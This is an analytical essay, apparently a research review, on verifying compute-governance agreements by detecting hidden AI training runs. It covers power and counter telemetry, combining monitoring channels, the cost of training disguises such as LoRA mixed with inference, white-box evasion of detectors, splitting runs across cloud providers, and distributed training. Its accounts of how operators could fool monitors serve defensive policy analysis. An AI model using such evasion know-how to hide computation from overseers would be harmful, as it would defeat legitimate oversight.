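In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses three times as much energy per token as inference, and they call this energy use a "fundamental physical constraint" on evaders. This holds if the two jobs process the same number of tokens, use the same number format and use the same energy per operation.

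A power reading doesn't show the number format or how many tokens were processed. In the A100 measurements, the most energy-intensive 32-bit operation used about nine times as much energy as the most energy-intensive 16-bit one. At those rates, training on a token with 16-bit numbers would use a third as much energy as inference on a token with 32-bit numbers. Few companies would serve a large model so inefficiently, but the comparison shows that training need not use three times as much energy per token as inference.

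If the verifier knew the number of tokens and had confirmed that everything ran in 16-bit format, training at 1.10 pJ per operation would still use about 1.5 times as much energy per token as inference at 2.19 pJ. But voltage may also change the energy per operation by a factor of 1.5, so this difference could disappear unless the verifier also knew the clock speed. Developers already change clock speeds to save energy in training. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares energy use per training token at different clock speeds on H100 and GB200 chips.

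Even when formats and voltages are identical, a power reading without a token count cannot distinguish hidden training from inference on more tokens, which can use just as much energy. Rahman and Tajdari are right that hidden training always uses some energy, which is why β is finite. Their detector's measured accuracy does not depend on the stronger claim, because the detector was trained on recordings.

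### How far the figures carry over

All the measurements behind the bound come from seven A100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, and most come from one chip. The formula applies to any chip, but the values of s, b and γ would differ on newer hardware. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's own energy counter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so they assumed an error of up to 5%. A verifier would use an outside meter, which also measures cooling and losses in the power supply. Including these would widen the range of possible overhead and raise β.

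The voltage factor of 1.5 is an estimate because the researchers did not have permission to set their machine's clock, which stayed within 3% during the main tests. An operator who could change the clock speed could probably widen the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The 0.56 pJ from the Hopper study is another sign that the range may be too narrow, although that test ran only arithmetic instructions instead of a complete job. If declared work could run at 0.56 pJ, β would rise from 1.16 to about 1.33.

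Other simplifications make the bound too high. It uses the chip's published top speeds, which real programs don't reach. With the speeds Kimpson and colleagues measured, the bound falls to 0.91. It also uses only the total energy, but limits on how quickly a chip can change its power might rule out some ways of hiding work.

The bound does not yet cover a whole facility. An operator with thousands of chips can choose how to divide declared work among them, and each chip then has its own energy and time limits. The worst case for the site depends on that division, which a single meter on the building's supply does not reveal.

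## What each added channel gains and costs

A single power reading can miss a lot of hidden computation, so a verifier could add the chips' counters, current probes, timing challenges and network taps. Kimpson and colleagues also mention antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the racks. Each adds information, but it also brings more false alarms, more equipment and another way for secrets to leak.

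### Why more observation should help

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari treat their results as a minimum. Whatever works with nine slow counters also works with more information, they argue, so extra channels can only make a monitor stronger. For an ideal detector this is easy to prove. Let D(k) be the highest detection rate that any rule can reach with k channels at a fixed false-alarm rate. With one more channel, the verifier can keep the old rule and ignore the new readings, so

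D(k + 1) ≥ D(k).

The proof assumes that the verifier knows the best rule, keeps the total false-alarm rate fixed and can collect the extra readings without any drawback. All three assumptions can fail for a real monitor.

A real verifier has to learn its rule from recordings, and it needs more of them as the number of channels grows. If a detector distinguished only high from low on each of nine counters, there would be 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs would provide fewer than three examples of each on average. With five more channels there would be 16,384 combinations, most of them with no example. Real detectors don't need to see every combination, but with many features and few runs they can rely on quirks of the recordings instead of signs of training. In one case, extra channels made the power-based estimate of the number of operations on a pair of V100 chips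 worse.

Forged readings can do more damage than useless ones. Suppose each of five channels gives a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average is above 0.5. The verifier's own current probe gives 0.9 for a hidden training run, but the operator has forged the other four channels to give 0.1. The average is 0.26, so the monitor misses a run that the probe alone would have caught. The verifier may not know which channels are forged and should be ignored, but it can check whether the channels disagree. If one channel shows an idle chip while the probe measures current typical of training, the verifier has grounds for an inspection.

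Channels can also reveal more together than they do separately. The amount of memory in use gives a rough idea of how many weights a model has, and energy use gives a rough idea of how many operations its training took. Neither shows how much data the developer used, but together they give the approximate number of training tokens. In terms of mutual information, with S for the secret and Y₁ and Y₂ for the two records,

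I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁).

The last term is what the second record reveals to someone who already has the first. It can be larger than what the second record reveals alone, so testing each sensor separately for leaks is not enough.

### Five channels and one disguise

Take five channels, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 40% miss rate, and a monitor that raises an alarm if any of them does. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

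1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

At a site with 10,000 honest chips, one round of checks would produce about 490 false alarms instead of 100.

How much the added channels improve detection depends on whether they miss the same runs. If each channel misses 40% of hidden runs and the misses are independent, a hidden run escapes all five with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If a single disguise defeats all five, the same 40% of runs escape every channel, and the verifier detects no more hidden runs than with one channel but gets nearly five times as many false alarms.

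For a fair comparison, the verifier has to hold the total false-alarm rate at 1%, which leaves each channel about 0.2%. Meeting that lower rate requires a stricter threshold, so each channel misses more training. How much more depends on the detector. If a channel's scores follow bell curves of the same width for permitted work and for training, a channel that misses 40% of training at a 1% false-alarm rate misses about 62% at 0.2%.

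| Monitor (alarm if any channel fires) | Total false-alarm rate | Misses if channels fail independently | Misses if one disguise defeats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| Five channels, thresholds unchanged | 4.9% | 1% | 40% |
| Five channels, stricter thresholds | 1% | 9% | 62% |
| Two channels, stricter thresholds | 1% | 25% | 50% |

If the number of false alarms allowed stays fixed, adding four channels that share the first one's weakness raises the miss rate from 40% to 62%. Adding one independent channel instead lowers it to 25%.

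Counting alarms also wastes information, because a channel that falls just short of its threshold contributes nothing. If the verifier adds up the five scores and sets one threshold for the total, independent channels miss only about 0.03% of training at a 1% false-alarm rate. But scores from the same chip tend to fluctuate together, since a busier chip draws more power and gets hotter. If every pair of channels has correlation ρ, then k channels are worth only

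n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five channels are worth 1.67 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than two, so the miss rate can never fall below about 9%, which two independent channels would achieve on their own. A verifier therefore gains more from finding a channel that fails for different reasons than from adding several similar ones.

### Whether real channels fail together

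The best evidence on this comes from LoRA fine-tuning mixed with inference. It was the hardest disguise both for Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, which missed 57% of it in the held-out test, and for Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, which missed 12–52% without the extra rule for detecting dips. If two channels miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same runs, the share that escapes both lies between

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) and min(m₁, m₂).

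If the probe and the counters missed runs independently, a monitor that used both would miss 7–30% of disguised runs. If every run that escaped the probe also escaped the counters, it would miss 12–52%, the same as the probe alone. The two studies used different chips and different versions of the disguise, so the true figure cannot be worked out from their results.

A large overlap is plausible, because LoRA's brief update leaves little trace in any measurement of the chip's activity. Other channels might not help much either. A facility meter would barely register a fine-tuning job on one chip, and a network tap would detect no gradient exchange if the job ran entirely on that chip.

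False alarms can overlap too. Prompt processing may resemble training in the readings of both a current probe and a facility meter. Three independent channels with 1% false-alarm rates would all raise a false alarm together only one time in a million. But if the same legitimate job triggered all three, their agreement would be very weak evidence of a violation, and an inspector who relied on the one-in-a-million figure would still be almost certain that one had occurred.

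How much a channel adds also depends on what the verifier already knows. In Kimpson and colleagues' analysis of hidden computation, a second power meter would not lower the bound, because the derivation already assumes a perfect meter. Re-running the declared work achieves little by itself but a great deal when combined with a trusted reading of the clock speed. A channel that seems worthless when tested alone may therefore be valuable alongside others.

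A search of preprints found no study that tests different numbers of channels against an operator who adapts to all of them. *Minos* (2026) reports that both power and performance data are vital for characterising GPU work accurately, but nobody in that study was trying to evade the system. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining their probe with other sensors but did not test the combination. Rahman and Tajdari kept the same nine counters through all five rounds of their contest and improved the detector with new examples and new features, such as the correlation between power draw and memory use. They showed that a verifier can get more out of the channels it already has, which is usually cheaper than installing another.

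### Checking a chip's counters against a wall meter

Rahman and Tajdari came closest to testing cross-checking directly when they compared a chip's reported power with the power the whole computer drew from the wall. They connected a desktop with an RTX 5080 card to a smart plug and took a reading from each source once a second during 49 runs. One run was an idle baseline, 12 were ordinary work and 36 were disguised training. The runs produced 13,571 pairs of readings, and the two readings in each pair were typically less than a tenth of a second apart.

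For the idle and ordinary runs, the best straight-line fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported chip power + 76 watts.

Each extra watt reported by the chip matched almost exactly one extra watt at the wall, and the rest of the computer used about 76 watts. Individual readings typically differed from the fitted line by 38 watts, or by 62 watts with the disguised runs included.

Much of the change came from four kinds of disguise: interrupting the rhythm of training, training during inference, diluting training with inference, and accumulating gradients over several batches. While these ran, the computer drew 180–230 watts more than the chip reported, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary machine-learning and scientific work. Most of the difference came from the main processor, which the chip's counters do not measure. The excess over the expected 76 watts was about three to four times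 the typical scatter of a single reading, so a verifier could probably have noticed it within seconds.

Rahman and Tajdari's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a monitor with both kinds of reading will catch disguises that the counters miss, because they did not train a detector on the wall readings or measure its false-alarm rate. In the held-out test, the detector that used only the counters already caught three of the four power-hungry disguises every time, and 87% of diluted training. Among disguises from the first four rounds, the two that this detector caught least often (59% and 80% of the time) showed no comparable excess on the wall meter. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure wall power for the white-box disguises, including the one that the detector caught only 43% of the time.

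The meter might have helped most against new disguises. Before Rahman and Tajdari retrained their detector, it caught only about half of the training that ran during inference or was diluted with inference. Both disguises drew the extra power, but that may be because of how Rahman and Tajdari wrote the programs. A legitimate job that keeps the main processor busy, such as preparing data, could raise a false alarm, and they list data processing among the kinds of work they did not test.

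The same check would be harder on a shared meter. A rack of 36 chips that draw 500 watts each uses 18 kilowatts, and an extra 130 watts for one disguised job is only 0.7% of that, so a rack meter is a poor cross-check on a single chip. It is more useful on a large run. If all 36 chips ran the disguise and each needed the same extra processor work, the excess would be about 4.7 kilowatts, or 26%.

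### Layers that fail separately and layers that don't

Rahman and Tajdari hope to combine readings from the chip, the cluster and the facility, so that an operator has to evade all of them at once. Baker and colleagues describe a larger design that goes beyond physical signals, with six layers of verification that they consider largely independent. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

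| Layer | How it could fail | What it has in common with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The operator breaks the chip's protection, or its maker builds in a flaw | Signed telemetry depends on the same protection |
| Network taps | The taps miss some traffic, or the verifier cannot decrypt it | Vetted devices and trusted computers, as for sensors |
| Physical sensors | The readings leave too much uncertainty, or someone tampers with a sensor | Vetted devices and trusted computers, as for taps |
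| Whistleblowers | Few people know, and all are loyal | Depends on the same staff as interviews |
| Interviews | Staff lie convincingly | Depends on the same staff as whistleblowing |
| National intelligence | Counterintelligence succeeds | Partly depends on the same staff |

The chip's own features are most clearly separate from devices outside it, because a flaw in the chip lets an operator falsify what the chip reports but not what a separate meter reads. Such flaws are common enough to plan for. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD, a figure cited by Baker and colleagues.

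Adding more features to the same chip does not give this separation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four mechanisms by which chips could report what they trained, prove which other chips they are connected to, prove where they are, or stop working without a valid licence. These mechanisms serve different purposes, but O'Gara and colleagues say that robust protection against tampering is essential. An operator who found a general way around that protection might defeat all four. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters have the same weakness, since they all reach the verifier through one path.

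Taps and sensors can both depend on trust in the chips. Kimpson and colleagues, in their work on facility meters, say that network taps require trust in the operator's hardware and power meters do not. Baker and colleagues instead plan for taps that both sides have vetted. Even with a vetted tap, the data on the cable come from the operator's chips, and the verifier can interpret them only if they are unencrypted or the operator hands over the keys. Sensors depend on re-running declared jobs. If the verifier used the same model of chip for the rerun, a backdoor in that design could compromise both the chip's own reports and the check on them.

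The chance of detection through staff can be calculated in the same way as for the five channels. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and the chance that at least one of them would report is 1 − 0.99⁸⁵, or about 57%. With ten people it is under 10%. The true chance is probably lower, because an operator would choose those ten for their loyalty, and automating AI research could reduce the number of people involved. But tampering with meters or chips also takes people, and Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers and interviews could therefore expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. This makes them a more useful addition to a set of sensors than another sensor would be.

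A monitoring layer helps only with the verification tasks it covers. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs obey the rules, that known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. If three independent layers each catch 60% of undeclared work on known chips, together they catch 94%. But if only one layer covers hidden data centres, also with a 60% detection rate, an operator that moves its training to a hidden data centre faces a 60% chance of detection, however good the sensors on the known chips are.

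By this standard, detecting training from power draw is only a small part of a complete system. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplementary method, because distinguishing development from deployment is too coarse to complete any of the four tasks. They count physical sensors as a full layer only when the verifier also accounts for total computation and checks the declared jobs.

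### A small set and a large set

A verifier with a limited budget might install one power meter per hall and network taps on the cables leaving the site. A more ambitious one might add the nine counters and a current probe for every chip, timing challenges, and taps between machines. The table compares these sets for a site with 10,000 chips monitored for 100 days.

| | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
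| Detection | Good for large synchronized runs, at least in simulation; weak for small jobs | Also covers small jobs, but LoRA mixed with inference may escape several channels |
| False alarms | Few sources, mainly honest jobs with a regular rhythm | More sources, and stricter thresholds to keep the total down |
| Size of the power and counter records | About 35 MB per meter | 1.6 TB from counters and about 5,000 TB from probes, even at their slower rate |
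| Equipment | Standard meters, and taps for roughly 0.01% of the cost of a very large site | 10,000 probes and recorders, and taps for up to another 1–2% of the site's cost |
| Acceptance by the operator | Two kinds of device to inspect, none inside the racks | More kinds of device, many next to the chips |

The large set is better at finding small violations, such as fine-tuning on a few chips. For a rule that applies only to very large runs, much of what it adds is detail that the verifier does not need and the operator does not want to reveal. The probes' record is about 2,500 times the size of a 2 TB model, though its size is only an upper limit on how much information could leak.

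Installing the sensors would also be a large project. Baker and colleagues expect that accurate accounting may need one sensor per chip, or millions worldwide. Measuring a single chip precisely may even require a new part between the chip and its power supply. One sensor per rack would be much simpler but less accurate.

Operators also have reason to resist a long list of devices, since any of them could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, open designs, scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit what each can transmit. Much of this work increases with the number of designs, so 10,000 identical meters may be easier to accept than five different kinds of sensor.

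The verifier can also use its channels in sequence. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification, then investigating the specific issue, then using more intrusive measures in a narrow area, and eventually pausing the chips temporarily. Suppose the verifier checks all 10,000 chips with one channel, at a loose threshold that flags 10% of honest chips. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, this would also flag about 90% of training. The verifier then attaches a current probe to only the flagged chips, again with a threshold that flags 10% of honest chips. If the two channels are independent, about 100 honest chips trigger both alarms, a total false-alarm rate of 1%. About 18% of training escapes, compared with 25% when either of two channels can raise the alarm, and 9,000 honest chips never need a probe.

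Unlike the simpler rule, the sequence never uses the probe if a disguise defeats the first channel. An operator could also stop training when inspectors arrive to fit the probe. The verifier could reduce both problems by installing the probes in advance, keeping them switched off until needed, and activating some at random on chips that have triggered no alarm. That would require almost as much equipment as the large set but would collect far less data.

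## What evasion costs and where it moves

A method that hides a training run from every sensor may still be too expensive to use. If it took ten times as many chips, few operators would try it. An expensive method can also fail, so a verifier needs to know how often each method works and what the operator gives up to use it.

### A common scale

Researchers report the cost of hiding in different units. Gargiulo and Kulp measured lost throughput, meaning how many fewer training tokens the chip processes each second. Kimpson and colleagues measured extra time per token for some disguises and, for others, how much more computation the model needs to become equally good. Both can be converted into the chip-hours needed for the same result, as a multiple m of an honest run:

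m = (1 + c)(1 + Δ),

where c is the extra time per token and Δ the extra tokens needed, both as fractions. If throughput falls by a share p, then 1 + c = 1/(1 − p), so losing half the throughput doubles the time. Gargiulo and Kulp's losses of 28.1% to 69.3% therefore mean that training takes about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

| Broad kind of disguise | Cost as reported | Chip-hours for the same result | Measured on |
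|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 28.1–55.8% less throughput | 1.4–2.3× | One H200, four models |
| Slowing training down | 39.1–41.7% less throughput | 1.6–1.7× | One H200, four models |
| Mixing full fine-tuning with inference | 48.1–56.2% less throughput | 1.9–2.3× | One H200, four models |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 33.8–69.3% less than full fine-tuning | 1.5–3.3×, but not like for like | One H200, four models |
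| Irregular timing | 159% more time per token | 2.6× | One A100 |
| Varying the work per step, first version | 267% more computation | 3.7× | A 30-million-parameter model |
| Varying the work per step, second version | 93% more computation, or 81% after retuning | 1.9× or 1.8× | A 30-million-parameter model |

The LoRA figures understate the slowdown because Gargiulo and Kulp compared the disguised version with full fine-tuning, which is slower than ordinary LoRA. LoRA takes about four operations per weight for each token, while full fine-tuning takes six. If that makes LoRA 1.5 times as fast, the disguised version takes 2.3 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary LoRA. LoRA also can't change a model as freely as full fine-tuning, so for some purposes it would not give the same result however long it ran.

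Slowing training further does not always hide more of it. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, irregular timing hid 24% of five-minute windows from their tracker when training took 2.6 times as long, but only 12% when it took 4.75 times as long.

Varying the work per step takes almost no extra time per token, but the model learns less from each one. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, with diminishing returns. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, a step on a batch of size B makes a fraction

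B / (B + B₀)

of the progress that a perfectly accurate gradient would allow. They measured B₀ at about 14, counting in small equal portions of data. Two steps of eight portions each make 8/22 + 8/22 = 0.73 units of progress. A step of one portion and a step of 15 use the same data but make only 1/15 + 15/29 = 0.58.

To measure the total extra training that disguise requires, Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, repeating each schedule three times. Honest training needed about 207 million tokens to reach the same loss as the second version of the disguise, so hiding took 93% more tokens. When they tuned the optimizer's settings separately for honest and disguised training, the difference fell to 81%.

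### What hiding a frontier run might cost

The 10^26-operation run in the earlier example takes 30,000 H100s about 96 days and costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the disguise adds 93% to the chip-hours, the cost rises to $268 million, and the operator needs either 186 days or 58,000 chips to finish in the original time. The first version of the disguise, which adds 267%, would stretch the run to almost a year on the original 30,000 chips.

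These figures assume that evasion adds the same percentage of computation at 1.4 billion times the scale of the experiment, which used about 7 × 10^16 operations. Kimpson and colleagues call this an open question. For the first version, their formula predicts 53% to 184% more computation as B₀ varies between 128 and 8. At the measured B₀ it predicts 163%, well below the 267% they observed, so the formula isn't reliable for extrapolation either.

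Gargiulo and Kulp's results weakly suggest that hiding training slows larger models less. Breaking up the optimizer update reduced throughput by 55.8% on a model with 4 billion weights, 34.1% on one with 14 billion and 28.1% on one with about 20 billion. But they report throughput losses for only four models, and the largest also had a different design.

A published cost of evading a particular monitor is also an upper limit, because an operator needs only one cheaper method that works. Gargiulo and Kulp say they explored only a limited set of disguises. The fall from 93% to 81% came from a modest search over optimizer settings, and a developer with a nine-figure training budget would search harder.

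### Should the operator know how the detector works?

An operator who has seen the detector may also find ways to evade it with less overhead. The white-box disguises in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* escaped the previous round's detector up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

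That comparison suits a cloud provider or a national regulator, which can keep its detector confidential, but not an agreement between rival states. Neither side is likely to accept a device it cannot inspect, so the operator would receive the detector as a condition of the agreement. Evaders would then normally have white-box access, and the relevant detection rates would be the 43% and 87% for the two white-box families.

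Rahman and Tajdari expect further white-box attacks to be much less effective once a detector has been trained on a few. But they leave open whether an evader with inside knowledge can always escape detection, and how much performance it would lose by doing so. Their conclusion that the economics of hiding are "unviable at frontier scale" is therefore a forecast, at least for white-box disguises.

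Kimpson and colleagues' figure of 93% already measures the burden on an evader with white-box access to the monitor. A monitor that is open to inspection can still be useful if every way of evading it is burdensome.

### A public method with secret timing

A verifier could publish its detector but keep secret the times at which it takes readings, drawing new random times for each period. Cryptographers do the same when they publish their ciphers and keep only the keys secret. Outside researchers could still try to break the method.

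Random timing makes it risky to drop the disguise even briefly. Suppose that an operator trains openly for a share u of the time and the verifier takes n readings at random moments, each with a 96% chance of detecting open training. At least one reading detects it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.96u)ⁿ.

With u = 5% and 100 readings, that is about 99%. Dropping the disguise 5% of the time would lower the operator's cost only from 1.93 to 1.84 times that of an honest run. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would also produce about one alarm in 100 readings, so the verifier would have to follow up before concluding anything.

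Occasional readings at secret times can force the operator to keep up a disguise constantly, while revealing much less about honest work than continuous recording would. Secret timing does not help against a disguise that works all the time, and it adds nothing to a meter that already records continuously. The operator must not be able to tell when the sensor is recording, but the operator also needs a way to confirm that the verifier took only the agreed number of readings. The verifier could give the operator a hash of the schedule in advance and reveal the schedule afterwards. None of the studies that measured the overhead of disguises tested such a scheme.

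### Who the price deters

Suppose that a hidden run is worth V to the operator, and would cost C without a disguise and mC with one. The verifier detects it on the first day with probability d, before the operator has spent much, and imposes a penalty F. If the run survives the first day, it finishes. Hiding then pays on average when

(1 − d)(V − mC) > dF, or V > mC + dF / (1 − d).

For the 10^26-operation run, mC is $268 million. In the facility-meter simulation, the verifier caught 87% of runs under this disguise within a day, so the last term is about 6.7 times the penalty. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would add less than $7 million to the value at which hiding pays, while a $1 billion penalty would add $6.7 billion. Without a large penalty, an operator caught early loses little and can try again, however good the detector is.

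A company competing for profit has reasons to avoid disguising a training run, even at moderate expense. It would need twice as many chips, or three more months while its competitors release new models, and it could lose its customers if the verifier caught it. A government that regards a model as vital to its security, or a group that wants one to cause harm, may not care about any of this. If it can pay and is willing to wait, a higher price delays the run but doesn't prevent it.

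Disguising a training run may delay a violator only briefly. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, seven months of progress would offset a 93% increase in chip time, and 14 months would offset a 267% increase. They would count a monitoring system as effectively safe if it forced a violator to spend three years or more on a frontier model. A disguise would have to multiply chip time by about 11 to stretch a typical 100-day run to three years, assuming the operator could not add chips. None of the disguises in the table adds nearly that much, so the verifier has to rely on finding the run and being able to stop it if the operator is willing to wait.

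### Splitting a run among providers

Monitoring can also lead an operator to move its training instead of disguising it. The operator can, for example, divide a run into pieces below the reporting threshold and place them with several cloud providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already raised the problem and proposed that providers share information about who is buying computation from different companies and check whether several accounts belong to one customer.

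Seferis and Fist turn this into a procedure. They build on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that each knows its customers. The provider records the hardware, duration and network traffic of every job, and flags a job if the total computation, the speed or the bandwidth between machines exceeds a threshold. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24. The providers or a central body then add up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and parallel jobs that exchanged a lot of data.

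The procedure is hard to evade by disguising a job, because extra activity can only make the job look bigger. But it measures size, so it also flags large inference services. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s could in principle perform 10^24 operations in under 12 days. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because, they argue, only a few companies can afford frontier training and unnecessary inspections are better than a missed run.

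A disguised training job large enough to exceed the threshold would still appear in the shared records, so Rahman and Tajdari go too far when they argue that the whole defence fails if tenants can disguise training from their provider. But someone would have to work out which flagged jobs were training, and a detector at each site could spare most honest customers an inspection. The records are useful only if providers in different countries share them, which Seferis and Fist consider the main obstacle.

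### Training with little communication

Seferis and Fist note that their method fails when separate jobs can train a model together while exchanging almost no data. Low-communication training methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, instead of synchronizing after every step. When Seferis and Fist assessed these methods, researchers had tested them on models of up to a billion parameters, with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist judged that frontier runs would still exchange conspicuous amounts of data at regular intervals.

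Later results make this less certain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Covenant-72B, a distributed run that compressed the data it exchanged 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Rahman also modelled training over ordinary internet connections, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, at sites small enough to avoid the strictest registration rule yet proposed. In this model, reaching the equivalent of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much as in one place.

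That multiple understates the loss, because it ignores that small sites have too little memory for the best size of model. With both effects included, Rahman's figures imply that distributed training needs about 1.3 times the computation of an efficient centralised run when the target is 10^24 operations, 4.3 times when it is 10^25 and 12 times when it is 10^26. The hardware for the three targets would cost $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion. The overhead of distributed training therefore rises steeply with the size of the run, whereas nobody has measured the overhead of a disguise at different scales of training.

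These results come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Rahman says the extrapolations are typically pessimistic about how well distributed training will work, so the true cost may be lower, and Google and others are still improving the methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

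Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues, more optimistically, that governments could easily keep track of the companies that can afford many small data centres because there are so few of them. Rahman's figures support this for 10^26 operations but not for 10^24, which would cost $1.6 million, an amount thousands of organisations could spend.

Honest companies also have reason to spread training across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and describes how hard it is to get permits and energy for bigger sites. A verifier would therefore have to distinguish honest companies from operators avoiding a threshold.

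### Registries, location checks and undeclared sites

A detector works only where the verifier has installed one. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres too large to hide, because satellites and the electricity grid reveal them, but small sites can escape both. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Like Shavit, they would track chips from the factory onward, and the narrow supply chain makes this easier.

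Inspectors could confirm a chip's location by visiting the data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they had access. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. But the check depends on a secret key inside the chip, and an operator that extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

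Rahman also wants governments to register clusters above a certain amount of memory as well as computing power. A memory threshold would force an operator either to register or to use sites that can hold only small models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough for text but not for gradients. Better compression would weaken this limit, so the verifier would have to revise it as training methods improved.

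Spreading a run over many sites also gives inspectors more chances to discover it. In Rahman's model, reaching the 10^26-operation target takes 4,706 sites. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of discovery, the probability that inspectors found at least one would be 99%. With two sites, enough for 10^24 operations, the probability would be 0.2%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes inspecting both randomly chosen and suspicious sites, and argues that evidence from one site could reveal the rest of the network.

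Rahman points out that finding an undeclared site does not prove that it took part in a training run. Inspectors who arrive while the chips are running could use a current probe or the chips' own counters to check for training. If the operator has already stopped the run, the inspectors would need records or witnesses instead.

At declared sites, registries and location checks can confirm that 10,000 chips are where the operator says they are, but not whether the chips are serving customers or training a prohibited model. Records shared by providers narrow the search to large jobs but don't show which of those jobs are training. If a registered data centre is allowed to run inference but not large training runs, the verifier therefore still needs an on-site detector or some other check of what the chips are doing.
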